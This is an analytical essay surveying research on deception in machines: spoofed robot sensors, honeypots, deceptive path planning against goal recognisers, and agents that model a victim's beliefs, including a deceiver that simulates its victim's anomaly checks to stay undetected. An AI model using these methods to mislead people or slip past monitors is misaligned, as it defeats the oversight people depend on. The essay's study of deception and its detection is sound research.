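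Finding the best set is harder, which Rahmani and colleagues prove using the knapsack problem, in which you choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. In their construction, each item corresponds to a place the robot might visit. The chance of the robot going there is proportional to the item's value, and altering the reading there uses up budget equal to the item's weight and sends the robot to the decoy. Choosing the best alterations is then equivalent to solving the knapsack problem. Deciding whether the deceiver can reach a given probability within a given budget is therefore NP-complete, so no method solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

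The proof depends on the alterations having different costs. When all the items weigh the same, you can pack the most valuable ones first, so the proof doesn't show that the problem is hard when every alteration costs the same.

To find the best alterations, Rahmani and colleagues write the problem as a mixed integer linear program, a standard form for which fast solvers exist. It has a yes-or-no variable for every possible alteration and a variable for the probability of reaching the decoy from each situation. They tested this method on a robot that has to cross a 5-by-5 grid from one corner to the opposite one while avoiding a hazardous cell in the middle, which serves as the decoy. The robot moves as intended 80% of the time and otherwise slips sideways. It doesn't know where it is, but seven sensors signal when it enters the cells they cover.

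| Budget | Probability of entering the hazardous cell |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.861 |
| 3 | 0.862 |
| 4 or more | 0.864 |

A single alteration causes most of the damage. It replaces one sensor's reading with another's and makes the robot turn north where it should have kept going east. The same method worked on larger grids, up to 45 by 45 cells, though the largest program had over 1.6 million variables.

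Under the definition, this is substitution, because the robot's controller works correctly on the wrong reading. The deceiver is trying to move the robot toward the hazard, not to cause as many errors as possible, so the best plans never changed the robot's action at two sensors where a wrong turn wouldn't have brought it closer. The robot can't discover the deception because its controller never checks whether a reading makes sense after the previous ones. A robot that kept a map might detect that it had got from one sensor to another too quickly.

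### Moving where the victim isn't looking

Even a victim with accurate sensors has to choose what to attend to. Karabag, Milzman and Topcu (2025), in *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness*, model a game between two players with opposite interests, in which one player can use only some of its sensors at each step and chooses them according to what is at stake. For example, a driver watches the car in front and ignores the speeds of cars in other lanes, because only the car in front affects whether he should brake.

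For each possible state of the game, the player works out how unsure it is that the game is in that state. It multiplies this by the difference in value between its best and worst choices there and adds up the results. Then it picks the sensors that most reduce the total. If the total never exceeds α, the player loses at most α/(1 − γ) on average compared with a player that sees everything, where γ is the factor by which the game discounts each later step. This guarantee holds only if the player is right about how its opponent behaves.

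In the main experiment, an attacker crosses an 11-by-11 grid towards a line, and a defender moves along the line to meet it. The defender's score is minus the horizontal distance between them when the attacker arrives, slightly discounted for time. At each step the defender can measure either the attacker's horizontal or vertical position, and the reading is exactly right 70% of the time.

When both sides play optimally, the attacker heads straight for the line and saves its sideways moves for the end, because the defender has time to follow earlier ones. So the defender spends the early steps measuring the vertical position. An attacker that knows this can instead move sideways early.

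| What the defender can see | What the attacker does | Defender's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Plays as expected | −0.894 |
| One coordinate at a time | Plays as expected | −0.958 |
| One coordinate at a time | Exploits the defender's beliefs | −2.876 |

The limited sensors do the defender little harm until the attacker departs from the expected plan. After that, the defender often believes the attacker is in the middle when it is near the edge. Even when the defender gets an accurate reading of the attacker's horizontal position, it tends to treat the reading as noise because it is so sure the attacker has gone straight. It corrects its belief only after several more readings.

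Karabag and colleagues also generated 100 random games. The opponent did better by exploiting the first player's beliefs, whichever of the limited methods the first player used to choose its sensors.

The attacker's play has been called deceptive, but it is less clearly so under the perceptual definition. The error clause holds because the defender is wrong about where the attacker is. The cause clause is the problem, because the deceptive act is the sideways move, and removing it also changes where the attacker is (as with the tank driven up to the wood in fog). The attacker exploits an expectation that the defender worked out for itself, not one that the attacker produced.

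This differs from another case that Karabag and colleagues mention, in which an army repeatedly sends false signals of an attack until the enemy stops paying attention, and then attacks. Without the false alarms, the enemy would probably have noticed the real attack, so this is blocked recognition. On the perceptual definition, then, a deceiver may work through the victim's attention, but only if it has done something to direct that attention.

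### Errors in the victim's own processing

A deceiver can also exploit the victim's rules for interpreting input without altering them. When the ends of two lines meet in the image, people normally see the lines as touching. A stage magician who controls where the audience sits can arrange two objects so that they only appear to touch, then seem to pass something solid through the join. The light reaching the audience accurately records the objects, and the rule works nearly everywhere else.

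Machines that assemble raw input into larger units can be deceived in the same way. For example, a program that monitors a computer network groups packets of data into sessions, such as someone fetching email. It can miss a session that took place or report one that didn't. Once it has identified the sessions, it can also miss a connection between two of them or report one that doesn't exist. These errors are also blocked and false recognition, but they involve categories further from the sensor.

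Researchers who study deception in networks add two errors about inconsistency. The victim may miss a contradiction that would have revealed the deception, or may see one where none exists. A deceiver could use the second error to make the victim dismiss a true report.

Accidents can produce the same outcomes. Brumley and colleagues place both attacks and accidents in the first two steps of the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a model of decision-making originally developed for fighter pilots. Observing is collecting information, and orienting is fitting it into what one already believes. *Causes and Effects of Perception Errors*, by Brumley and Kopp, extends the model to the processes within the orienting step. Since a faulty sensor and a sabotaged one can produce the same reading, an attacker may be able to pass off sabotage as a fault. Here too, only the explanation clause distinguishes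 an attack from an accident.

### Is a jammed radar deceived?

Suppose the noise on the jammed radar hides an aircraft. In the formulas, the operator's recogniser can return only yes or no, so his failure to report the aircraft counts as a no, and every condition for blocked recognition holds. But the operator knows he can't tell whether an aircraft is there, and he isn't mistaken about anything.

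Kopp and colleagues have a similar problem. They define deception as an act, or a deliberate failure to act, that aims to create or maintain a false belief. But they also say that overt degradation and denial leave the victim uncertain and aware of the interference. So two of the forms they list aren't deception by their own definition, unless the uncertainty is meant to lead to a false belief.

Requiring that the victim not notice the interference would exclude the jammed radar, but it would also exclude too much else. Suppose an army jams the radar from the north so that the operator expects a raid from there, and then sends its aircraft in from the south. The operator has to notice the jamming for the trick to work. A pilot may also know that the enemy uses decoys and still report a decoy as a tank. The requirement would also mean little for a spam filter or a frog, which may have no way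 of noticing interference.

A better definition gives the recogniser a third possible answer, "cannot tell", and counts recognition as blocked only when the victim answers no. When a victim can't report an answer, its behaviour has to stand in for one. A bird that overlooks a stick insect hops on as it would from an empty branch, which counts as answering no. The radar operator warns someone or tries another radar, which he wouldn't do under a clear sky, so his answer is "cannot tell".

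The jammed operator is therefore not deceived about the aircraft, but he might still be deceived about something else. If he thinks the radar is faulty, he is wrong about whether anyone is jamming it. If the radar drives an alarm that can only ring or stay silent, the jamming may keep it silent, and a commander who relies on the alarm will believe the sky is empty.

A drawback of this verdict is that it excludes from deception much of what Bell and Whaley call dazzling. An enemy who intercepts a coded message usually knows it is coded, and so is ignorant of its meaning but not deceived. The same is true of a German officer who couldn't work out which of the five Third Armies was the real one. Military writers would probably still call that a successful deception, and a planner may not care about the difference.

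The difference matters in a simulation by Kopp and colleagues, in which 50 agents played the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each agent remembered the last three moves that opponents had made against it, and deceivers could tamper with this memory before a game, at a cost. Corruption changed remembered betrayals into cooperation, while degradation replaced all three moves with random ones. Corruption could spread at costs up to about 0.9 per game, where payoffs ranged from 0 to 5. Early trials suggested that degradation couldn't last at costs above 0.2.

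But the victims of degradation were never uncertain. They treated the random moves as real memories, so their errors were random. The simulation left out denial because a victim of denial would always know to betray the attacker. It therefore doesn't measure how much a deceiver gains when the victim knows it is uncertain.

### The projected teapot

The effort a deception takes also depends on where in the channel the deceiver acts. In an online thought experiment, a learning program walks around a building and predicts its next sensor readings. Everything it encounters is real except one teapot, which a demon projects directly onto its sensors.

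At first the demon only has to supply an image of a teapot. When the program picks up the teapot, the demon must also supply the feel of it. When the program makes tea, the real water and teabag fall to the floor, so the demon has to hide them and fake the weight and warmth of a full pot. By the time the program slips on the water, the demon must replace nearly everything the program senses, because each real consequence it hides has further consequences.

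A rubber tank needs much less attention. Without further effort by the army, it casts a shadow, looks larger as the pilot approaches and hides whatever is behind it. A deceiver that changes the readings instead of the object must produce these effects itself. The dummy fails only where a real tank would do something different, such as leave tracks.

An easier option for the demon is to let the program see the water but make it think the ceiling leaks. This works only if the program already thought the ceiling might have a crack and the demon knows this. The defender in Karabag's game supplied its own cover explanation of this kind. It knew its sensor was sometimes wrong, so it could dismiss accurate readings as noise.

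For most victims, it seems too strong to suggest, as the thought experiment does, that a deception must eventually either spread to everything they sense or collapse. People don't test each new belief against all their others, and they tend to ignore small discrepancies. A deceiver can also choose something that the victim is unlikely to investigate. A man who sells snake oil as a cure for depression doesn't have to fake a world in which it works, because his customers won't run a clinical trial.

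## What the deceiver must know about the victim's categories

Most deceptions depend on the deceiver's act fitting the victim's categories. The deceiver may therefore need to know which categories the victim has, which inputs trigger them, and how the victim responds when one is triggered. A snake oil seller, for example, can succeed with an unconvincing story because he knows how his customers will test it.

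### Categories, triggers and responses

*Psychological Vulnerabilities to Deception, for Use in Computer Security* (Yuill, Denning and Feer, 2007) describes how a network could hide three valuable computers from hackers by disguising them as printers. When a hacker scans the network, the three computers show a printer's operating-system signature. The real printers are named after cities, such as Boston, and so are the three computers. After finding a few printers, the hacker associates city names with printers and passes over the computers.

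The disguise works only if the hacker sorts machines into types, recognises printers by the features the defenders have copied, and ignores printers. If he runs the same attack on every machine he finds, the disguise won't slow him down. If he tests each machine by sending it a page to print, the copied names and signatures won't fool him. If he wants to read what the staff have been printing, he will take the three computers for printers, as the defenders planned, and attack them first.

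Under the perceptual definition, the defenders have still deceived that last hacker, because he reports printers where there are none and would have recognised the computers without the disguise. But they gain nothing by it. A deceiver therefore needs to know how the victim will respond only if it wants to benefit from the deception.

Yuill and colleagues want deception to benefit the deceiver, so they count it as successful only if the victim receives it, interprets it as intended and then does what the deceiver wanted. In their example, Cliff Stoll was investigating a break-in at a Lawrence Berkeley Labs server and discovered that the hackers were looking for information on nuclear weapons. He posted a false file that said where to write for such information, and the hackers fell for it. Hackers looking for credit card numbers would probably have ignored the same file.

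The triggers for a category depend on the victim's sensors as well as its habits. In *Acting Deceptively*, a study of robots that deceive, Wagner and Arkin point out that camouflage based on colour won't deceive a robot that relies on infrared. Even if that robot and a human soldier share the category "vehicle", a deceiver may need a different disguise to fool each of them.

### What the victim expects

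The same input can be enough to deceive one victim and far too little for another, depending on what each expects. Yuill and colleagues illustrate this with honeypots, which are decoy computers that defenders set up for hackers to find. A computer offers its services through numbered ports, and hackers expect to find a web server on port 80 but not on port 22. If a hacker tests port 80 and gets any reply, he will assume he has found a web server. A honeypot would have to give him much more evidence to convince him that there was a web server on port 22.

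Suppose, for example, that 95% of the machines that answer on port 80 and 1% of those that answer on port 22 are web servers, and that the hacker wants to be 90% sure he has found one. On port 80, a reply is enough. On port 22, a reply leaves him with odds of 1 to 99 that the machine is a web server. He needs odds of 9 to 1, so he needs further evidence that is 891 times as likely to come from a web server as from anything else.

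Expectations also help protect a deception that has already begun. A hacker who has broken into a honeypot database may notice that it responds extremely fast. If he already believes it is the company's real database, he will conclude that it runs on a powerful machine, when in fact it is fast because nobody else is using it. Writers on military deception therefore advise reinforcing what the enemy already believes instead of trying to change it.

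A victim that expects deception makes the opposite mistake and fails to recognise something genuine. In the Second World War, the Germans obtained Allied plans several times and often dismissed them as plants. The explanation clause excludes these cases because the Allies had lost the plans by accident. A defender could cause the same mistake on purpose. Yuill and colleagues suggest giving real computers some features of honeypots so that a suspicious hacker avoids those computers.

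Expectations are hard for the deceiver to know because they are in the victim's head and can change. Yuill and colleagues recommend inferring them from things outside the victim. For example, all hackers work on networks that follow the same technical standards, which shape what they expect. Because this knowledge is about hackers in general, it may be wrong about a particular one.

Alternatively, the deceiver can create the expectation it needs. That is what the city names do, and military writers call it conditioning.

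### The seller who is honest ten times

The economists Ettinger and Jehiel have built a theory of deception on expectations of this kind. According to Wagner and Arkin, they define deception as choosing actions to manipulate beliefs and exploit the resulting "erroneous inferences". In their theory, the victim makes these errors because it groups situations into coarse classes, learns how others behave on average across each class, and expects that average behavior in every situation in that class.

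Suppose many sellers have each made ten small deals honestly and then cheated in one large deal, and that buyers can look up the record. Another such seller now offers a large deal. A buyer who pools all the past deals finds that sellers cheated in 1 out of 11, so he puts the chance of being cheated at about 9%. A buyer who keeps a separate record for large deals finds that sellers cheated in all of them, so he refuses the deal.

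The pooling buyer's average is correct across all deals but misstates the risk of the large one he is being offered. Suppose he gains 100 if the large deal is honest and loses 500 if it isn't. He expects to gain about 45 (10/11 of 100, minus 1/11 of 500), so he accepts. If there were only three small deals for each large one, he would put the risk at 25% and expect to lose 50. For the buyer to accept, the seller needs more than five honest deals for each dishonest one. In general, the ratio of honest to dishonest deals must exceed the buyer's possible loss divided by his possible gain.

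To calculate this, the seller has to know that the buyer pools his records and what the buyer stands to gain and lose. He doesn't need to know anything else about the buyer's thinking.

In the notation, the category is "an honest deal", and the buyer falsely recognises one. The ten small deals mislead him, although each was honest. Without them the record would contain only large deals and cheating, so the cause clause holds. Whether the explanation clause holds depends on why the seller was honest. A seller who was honest by habit and gave in to temptation once would leave the same record without having built it to mislead anyone.

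The buyer may have good reason to pool past deals. Finer classes contain fewer cases, so if he sorted deals by size, season and type of goods, he might find none like the one on offer. A buyer with little experience may have to use coarse classes, which the seller can exploit.

### Where the knowledge comes from

The fit between act and victim can come about in at least four ways, and they require very different things of the deceiver.

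| Level of knowledge | How the act comes to fit the victim | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in the individual | Selection or training keeps what worked on past victims | A stick insect | The victims may change |
| Input and output | The deceiver tries things and watches what happens | A coin trick on a vending machine | A failed attempt may warn the victim |
| The victim's internals | The deceiver examines the rules the victim follows | A spammer with a copy of the filter | The victim may replace its rules |
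| Theory of mind | The deceiver models what the victim perceives, believes and wants | A poker player who bluffs | The model may be wrong or too shallow |

Selection has given the stick insect a shape that deceives birds, but the insect knows nothing about how birds see. Wagner and Arkin call this tacit or implicit knowledge, but it is at least as accurate to say that the insect has the right shape and no knowledge. Selection can produce deception in machines too. Wagner and Arkin describe an experiment by Floreano and colleagues in which robots evolved to signal that they were near food when they were not. This happened in colonies of genetically dissimilar robots, with selection acting on individuals.

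An individual that can learn can discover how to deceive a victim without waiting for evolution. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trickster who discovers that he can put a coin attached to a rod into a vending machine, wait for the can and pull the coin out again. He has learned what the machine accepts as payment and what it does next, and he doesn't need to know how it works inside. Computer scientists call this black-box access, meaning that the deceiver can choose the victim's inputs and see its outputs, but can't see what happens in between.

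White-box access lets the deceiver also see the rules that connect what the victim perceives to its categories. Consider a spammer whose message contains 20 words that might set off a filter. By leaving words out, he can make over a million versions (2²⁰), but from each one he sends, he learns only whether the filter let it through. If he has a copy of the filter, he can look up how much each word counts and remove those that count most toward marking the message as spam. He can also test messages at home, where nobody will notice a thousand rejections.

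People rarely have white-box access to one another. A theory of mind partly substitutes for it by letting the deceiver guess what the victim has seen and what it will conclude. The guess may be poor, but unlike trial and error, it can cover situations that neither party has met before.

### A robot that asks about the seeker's sensors

Wagner and Arkin tested whether a deceiver does better when it knows more about its victim. In their simulation, a robot hides in one of three corridors, and a second robot, the seeker, may search only one. Before hiding, the first robot lays a false signal, which can be a heat signature, a sound or a set of tracks. The seeker can have any combination of infrared, auditory and visual sensors, including none, which gives eight types of seeker. The experimenters chose the type at random.

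The hider could ask up to three questions, such as whether the seeker had an infrared sensor, and the seeker always answered truthfully. The hider then calculated where each possible signal would lead the seeker to think it was hiding, and chose the signal most likely to send the seeker to the wrong corridor.

The seeker missed the hider 78% of the time (±5 percentage points) with no questions and 95% of the time (±3) with three. A seeker that guessed would miss 67% of the time. Wagner and Arkin report 30 runs for each number of questions, but a run presumably contained several games, because 30 single games would not give such narrow margins.

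A short calculation comes close to these results. It assumes that the seeker always follows a signal it can sense and otherwise guesses. A hider that knows nothing has a 1/2 chance of picking a signal the seeker can sense, so it escapes in 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 of games, or 83%. Asking one question raises this to 92%, and asking two raises it to 96%. A third question doesn't help, because a hider that has heard "no" twice will try the remaining signal whatever the answer.

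Both sets of figures include lucky escapes, in which the seeker sensed nothing and guessed wrong. These aren't deceptions, because the signal had no effect. On the same assumptions, the share of games in which the seeker follows a false signal rises from 50% to 88%, so knowledge has a larger effect on deception than on escape rates.

The hider already knew that the seeker distinguished three corridors and would search the most likely one, so the experiment varied only the hider's knowledge of the triggers. Wagner and Arkin conclude that the results link theory of mind to success in deception. But the questions were about the seeker's equipment, so a list of its parts would have helped the hider as much as any insight into its beliefs.

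They also ran the game with two small wheeled robots. On its way to each hiding place, the hider tended to knock over some of three coloured markers, and the seeker could use the fallen markers to work out where it had gone. To deceive the seeker, the hider set off towards one place, knocked over the markers for it and then turned towards another. This worked in 15 of 20 trials, but that total is weak evidence, because a seeker that guessed would go to the wrong place at least that often in about 30% of such experiments. The stronger evidence is that the seeker went to the wrong place in all 13 trials in which the hider knocked over the right markers, which would happen by luck about once in 200 experiments.

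The experiment with physical robots didn't vary how much they knew about each other, so it doesn't test whether a better model helps. It does show that a rough model can be enough. The hider predicted the seeker's conclusions from its own practice drives, in which it knocked over the red marker on every trip to the centre, while the seeker had knocked it over on only half of its trips. This difference didn't matter, because for both robots a fallen red marker with the others standing indicated the centre.

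### Deceivers that model the victim's beliefs

Alon and colleagues describe a deceiver that does reason about beliefs. They classify agents by depth of mentalising, the number of layers in an agent's model of others. An agent at depth −1 simply reacts and treats everyone else as part of its surroundings. At depth 0, an agent assumes that others are at depth −1 and tries to work out which type they are. At depth 1, it assumes that others are at depth 0, so it can predict how its actions will change their beliefs. An agent can't correctly model one that is deeper than itself, because it would have to contain a complete model of itself as seen by the other.

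Their main experiment is a repeated bargaining game with 12 rounds. In each round a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money, and if it refuses, both get nothing. The receiver is at depth 0 and knows three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two want to keep as much as they can, but differ in how much they must keep for a deal to be worth making. Both start with offers close to zero, which the receiver can raise by refusing. It can't influence the random sender, so its best policy with that type is to accept every offer.

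A sender at depth 1 knows all this and pretends to be random. It begins with a fairly high offer, which a selfish sender would hardly ever make. If a selfish sender makes this offer 1% of the time, and a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers about 9% of the time, a receiver that first thought the three types equally likely now puts the chance of a random sender at 82%. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting, because a random sender could make any offer at any time. On average, the sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected it to.

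Alon and colleagues define a false belief by comparing probabilities. The victim holds one if, throughout some period, it thinks a wrong type at least as likely as the deceiver's true type:

P(wrong type | history) ≥ P(true type | history)

Taken literally, this is too easy to satisfy. The model of a receiver at depth 0 doesn't include senders at depth 1, so the receiver is always wrong about such a sender's type, even when the sender is honest. Alon and colleagues recognise this and apply the same comparison to what they call the persona, which covers what the sender wants but not its depth. The receiver in the game is also wrong about the persona, since it believes that a selfish sender is random. This corresponds closely to substitution in the perceptual definition, with the types as categories and the most likely type as the recogniser's report.

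The formula doesn't require the deceiver to have caused the mistake. Alon and colleagues add other conditions to cover this. The false belief must lead the victim to act against its own interests, and the deceiver must do at least as well as it would by any honest policy. They also require the deceiver to mentalise more deeply than the victim.

The receiver's weakness is that it only compares the types it knows. "Random" fits the offers better than the other types do, but the receiver never checks whether it fits well. Alon and colleagues let the receiver conclude that none of its types fits. It simulates 200 sequences of offers from each type and checks whether the real sequence looks typical, partly by measuring how much a file-compression program can shrink it, since a long run of identical offers shrinks too much. It also checks whether its total earnings are in the expected range. When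 no type passes both checks, the receiver refuses every further offer, which lowers both players' earnings.

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), an earlier version of the work, says that a deceiver needs to know which actions create false beliefs and which avoid disclosing its intentions. The checks make the second kind of knowledge much more important. The sender has this knowledge because it can simulate the receiver, including the checks, and predict when the checks will fail, which is effectively white-box access. It still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers and make some generous ones. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

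This protection lowers the receiver's earnings when it meets a sender that really is random. With the loosest settings tested, the receiver wrongly broke off relations with such a sender in somewhat under half of the games, and its average earnings fell from about 0.5 per round to about 0.4. With the strictest settings, it broke off relations almost every time. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism overly aggressive.

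A deceiver can also fail because of its own depth. In a second game, only the row player may know which of two payoff tables applies. The numbers below are what the column player must pay the row player.

| Table and row | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

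A simple row player that treats the three columns as equally likely prefers the top row in Table 1, where its average payoff is 2 instead of 2/3, and the bottom row in Table 2. A column player at depth 0 therefore infers the table from the row played and picks the column where it loses nothing. A row player at depth 1 can exploit this inference by playing the bottom row in Table 1. The column player then concludes that the table is Table 2, picks the left column and loses 4.

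A column player at depth 2 expects the trick and picks the right column, so the would-be deceiver loses 2. The row player can't conceive of an opponent that expects the trick, so it attributes the strange choices to random errors and carries on.

### Does a deceiver need a theory of mind?

Alon and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is "the necessary mechanism" of deception. *The Deception Theorem* (2008), an informal blog post, similarly claims that only an agent that ascribes beliefs and wants to others can deceive them. Both conclusions follow from the definitions used. Alon and colleagues require the deceiver to have the deeper model, and the post defines deceiving as wanting someone to believe something untrue and carrying out a plan to make them believe it.

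Alon and colleagues' own examples suggest that a much simpler model of the victim can be enough. In their bargaining game, a receiver at depth 0 refuses offers from a selfish sender at depth −1 to make it offer more, and they count this as deception. But the receiver models the sender as something that merely reacts and has no beliefs to falsify, and they put the sender's "mind" in quotation marks.

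The post's main example is a wasp trap, a jar with a little jam and water in it and a small hole in the lid. The smell leads wasps to food that seems safe to take, but once inside they can't get out. Whoever made the trap presumably had a theory of mind, but didn't need one to make it, because it would be enough to have noticed that old jam jars fill up with dead wasps.

Under the perceptual definition, the wasp falsely recognises safe food and the vending machine falsely recognises a payment. Stick insects and predatory fireflies also count as deceivers if evolved function can satisfy the explanation clause. Theory of mind is then one way to find an effective deception, and it is especially useful when the victim is unfamiliar or the deceiver can't risk a failed attempt.

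The post also argues that a victim without a theory of mind can never know that anyone has deceived it, because it has no concept of an agent that wants it to be wrong. This seems right but matters less than it sounds, because the receiver with the extra checks has no such concept either, and it can still discover that its partner isn't any of the types it knows and stop cooperating. However, it can't tell a deceiver from an honest partner that behaves unusually, which is one reason it raises so many false alarms.

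### Changing the victim's categories

A deceiver may also try to change the categories themselves. Zack Davis's essay *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* argues against a common defence of this, which is that definitions can't be false, so anyone may draw a word's boundary wherever it suits them.

Davis starts from the idea that people use categories to make predictions, and that some categories are better for this than others. Suppose someone has picked a whole number from 1 to 8 and you have to guess roughly how large it is. With no other information, your expected squared error is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces the error only to 5, while learning whether it is in the lower or upper half reduces it to 1.25. Both facts rule out half the numbers, but the second helps more because it groups numbers of similar size.

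The main example is a factory that sorts two kinds of object. "Bleggs" are blue and egg-shaped and contain vanadium, while "rubes" are neither blue nor egg-shaped and contain none. Knowing an object's kind reduces the expected squared error in predicting its features from 13.63 to 1.38. The engineer who programs the sorting machine also has a stake in the firm that supplies the objects, and the factory pays that firm $2 for each object the machine labels a blegg and $1 for each it labels a rube. So he redraws the boundary of "blegg" to include some rubes. The labels now reduce the error only to 4.12, but the supplier earns more. The new boundary is better only for someone who values the supplier's income as well as accuracy.

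Davis compares this to a receipt for 60 gold bars and 20 silver ones when the delivery contains 40 of each. In one version the seller is lying, and in the other he uses "gold" to include silver bars with odd serial numbers. In both cases the buyer knows what to expect and isn't surprised. Since the receipt, the metal and the buyer's expectations are identical, Davis sees no functional difference between reserving the right to lie sometimes and adopting a category that is wrong equally often. Davis places such categories on a continuum between honest description and saying whatever benefits the speaker, and calls the points in between partially deceptive.

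By contrast, the perceptual definition doesn't count this buyer as deceived. He expects 40 gold bars and gets 40. If you asked him whether a single bar marked "gold" was gold, he should say that he can't tell, like the operator of the jammed radar. The receipt is less informative than it should be, but it hasn't made him wrong about anything. A buyer who doesn't know about the special meaning falsely recognises 20 gold bars, and the redefinition works exactly as a lie would.

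The case is harder when the victim adopts the new category. Suppose the engineer persuades the factory's owner that "blegg" properly includes the extra rubes. Every label is correct by the owner's new standard, so the error clause seems not to be met. But a category depends on how the victim responds to things, not on what it calls them. If the owner still sends bleggs to be drilled for vanadium, "contains vanadium" is the category that guides what he does, and the labels still make him wrong about which objects belong to it. The error would disappear only if he stopped caring about vanadium, and then the engineer would have changed what the owner wants.

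An awkward category can have an innocent explanation. Davis allows that values can legitimately shape categories. "Poison" is a useful category for people who want to avoid being poisoned, even if it seems strange to a chemist with no interest in human health. Davis also holds that agents who systematically depart from efficient categories are best understood as deceiving each other or themselves. This goes too far if it means that a bad category is enough to show deceit. Suppose the supplier changed its paint years ago and nobody has adjusted the sorting machine since. The machine might mislabel exactly the same objects as the engineer's version does. As with the abandoned harvester that looks like a tank, you would have to find out why the boundary is where it is.

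## Deceiving an observer that infers goals from behaviour

A pilot can report a tank after a single look, but an observer who wants to know where a vehicle is going has to watch it for a while, and his guess may change at every turn. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the example of a convoy escorting a VIP to one of five possible destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. The observer can see the convoy throughout, so the convoy can mislead him only through its choice of route.

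Computer scientists call the observer's task goal recognition, which means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In the perceptual definition, the input x is the sequence of the agent's positions so far, and the categories are the possible goals, such as "heading for the station". The recogniser gives each goal a probability instead of answering yes or no. The man who packs a suitcase also deceives his neighbours about a plan, but they observe only one act.

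### Counting wasted steps

The usual recogniser assumes that travellers take the shortest route. For each goal, it adds the distance already travelled to the shortest remaining distance, then subtracts the shortest distance from the start. The result is the number of steps the traveller has wasted if it is heading for that goal. The more waste, the less likely the goal. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, use this formula for a naive observer:

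P(g | path) = b(g) × e^(−waste(g)) / Z

Here b(g) is the probability the observer gave to goal g at the start, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a traveller moves one square at a time on an open grid. Its real goal is 7 squares north and 3 east of the start, and a decoy is 7 north and 3 west, so both are 10 steps away. At first the observer thinks either is equally likely to be the goal.

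| Position relative to the start | Steps wasted for the real goal | Steps wasted for the decoy | Probability of the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 north | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 north, 1 west | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| 4 north, 2 west | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| 4 north, 1 east | 0 | 2 | 12% |

A traveller going to the decoy has to go west anyway, so two steps west waste nothing. A traveller going to the real goal would have to undo both, wasting 4 steps in total, so the observer puts the odds on the decoy at e⁴, or about 55 to 1.

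The distance already travelled is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, and Masters and Sardina's probabilities depend only on where the traveller started and where it is now. This lets a planner map the probabilities in advance, but it also makes the recogniser easy to fool. If the traveller walks straight through the decoy and continues east, the formula still gives the decoy a probability of 88% two squares later. Masters and Sardina point out that a human observer would have ruled out the decoy as soon as the traveller failed to stop there.

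The 98% figure also depends on how much weight the observer gives each wasted step. If he gave each step a tenth of that weight, 4 wasted steps would raise the decoy's probability to only 60%. The decoy would still be the more likely goal, so a deceiver that only needs to know which goal the observer favours doesn't need to know the weight.

### Simulation and dissimulation as numbers

Masters and Sardina use these probabilities to measure Bell and Whaley's two routes to deception. Simulation is the probability of the likeliest wrong goal minus that of the real one. When the decoy has 98%, simulation is 0.96. They measure dissimulation by the observer's uncertainty, using Shannon's entropy:

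H = −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g)

The published formula lacks the minus sign, presumably by mistake. When the observer assigns each goal a probability of 50%, H is 1 bit, the maximum for two goals. When it assigns the decoy 98%, H is only 0.13 bits, because the observer is nearly certain, though wrong.

They call a step truthful if the real goal is likelier than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. Under the perceptual definition, an observer who gives each goal 50% isn't deceived, because he can't tell which is real, like the operator of the jammed radar. An observer who gives the decoy a 98% probability is deceived, because he has substituted the decoy for the real goal and would have identified the real goal if the traveller had gone east.

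### The last deceptive point

The last deceptive point is the final position on a path where the observer doesn't yet think the real goal is the most likely one. After it, the observer favours the real goal until the traveller arrives. Masters and Sardina measure how late this point comes by the shortest remaining distance to the real goal, because a traveller could increase the number of steps taken indefinitely by walking in circles. In their example, one path reaches its last deceptive point at step 312 with 200 steps to go, and another reaches it at step 203 with 10 to go. The second path is better for the deceiver because it leaves the observer less time to react.

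A short calculation shows how close the traveller can get. Let a be the distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance from the start to the decoy, and c the distance between the two goals. On the shortest route between the goals, take the point where neither is likelier, and call its distance from the real goal β. It is then c − β from the decoy. The waste is equal for both goals, so:

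β − a = (c − β) − b

β = (c + a − b) / 2

On the grid, β is (6 + 10 − 10)/2, or 3. Whatever path the traveller takes, the observer will favour the real goal once the traveller is less than 3 steps from it. Walking 7 squares north and then 3 east keeps the goals tied until that point, and it is also one of the shortest routes. Going to the decoy first takes 16 steps instead of 10 and does not delay recognition any longer.

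The decoy's position determines how long the traveller can keep the observer uncertain. If the decoy lies further along the same road as the real goal, β is 0 and the uncertainty can last until the traveller arrives. If the decoy lies on the way to the real goal, the uncertainty ends as soon as the traveller passes it. With several decoys, the smallest β sets the limit. On a grid, there may be no position exactly that far from the real goal, so the true limit can be slightly larger.

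Masters and Sardina compared several kinds of path on 50 problems. They used maps from video games and added three false goals to each problem. The table shows how many paths were deceptive at each of two points before they reached the radius within which every step is truthful.

| Route | Average cost | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
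| To a decoy, then to the real goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| To a point on the radius, then to the real goal | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, avoiding every truthful step | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Visiting a decoy makes the journey 74% longer, while avoiding truthful steps makes it only 15% longer. The top row shows a weakness in the measure. At the halfway point, 40% of the direct paths counted as deceptive because the observer had too little information, although those travellers did nothing to mislead anyone. The cause clause excludes these cases because the direct path is the natural baseline, so taking it left the observer no worse off.

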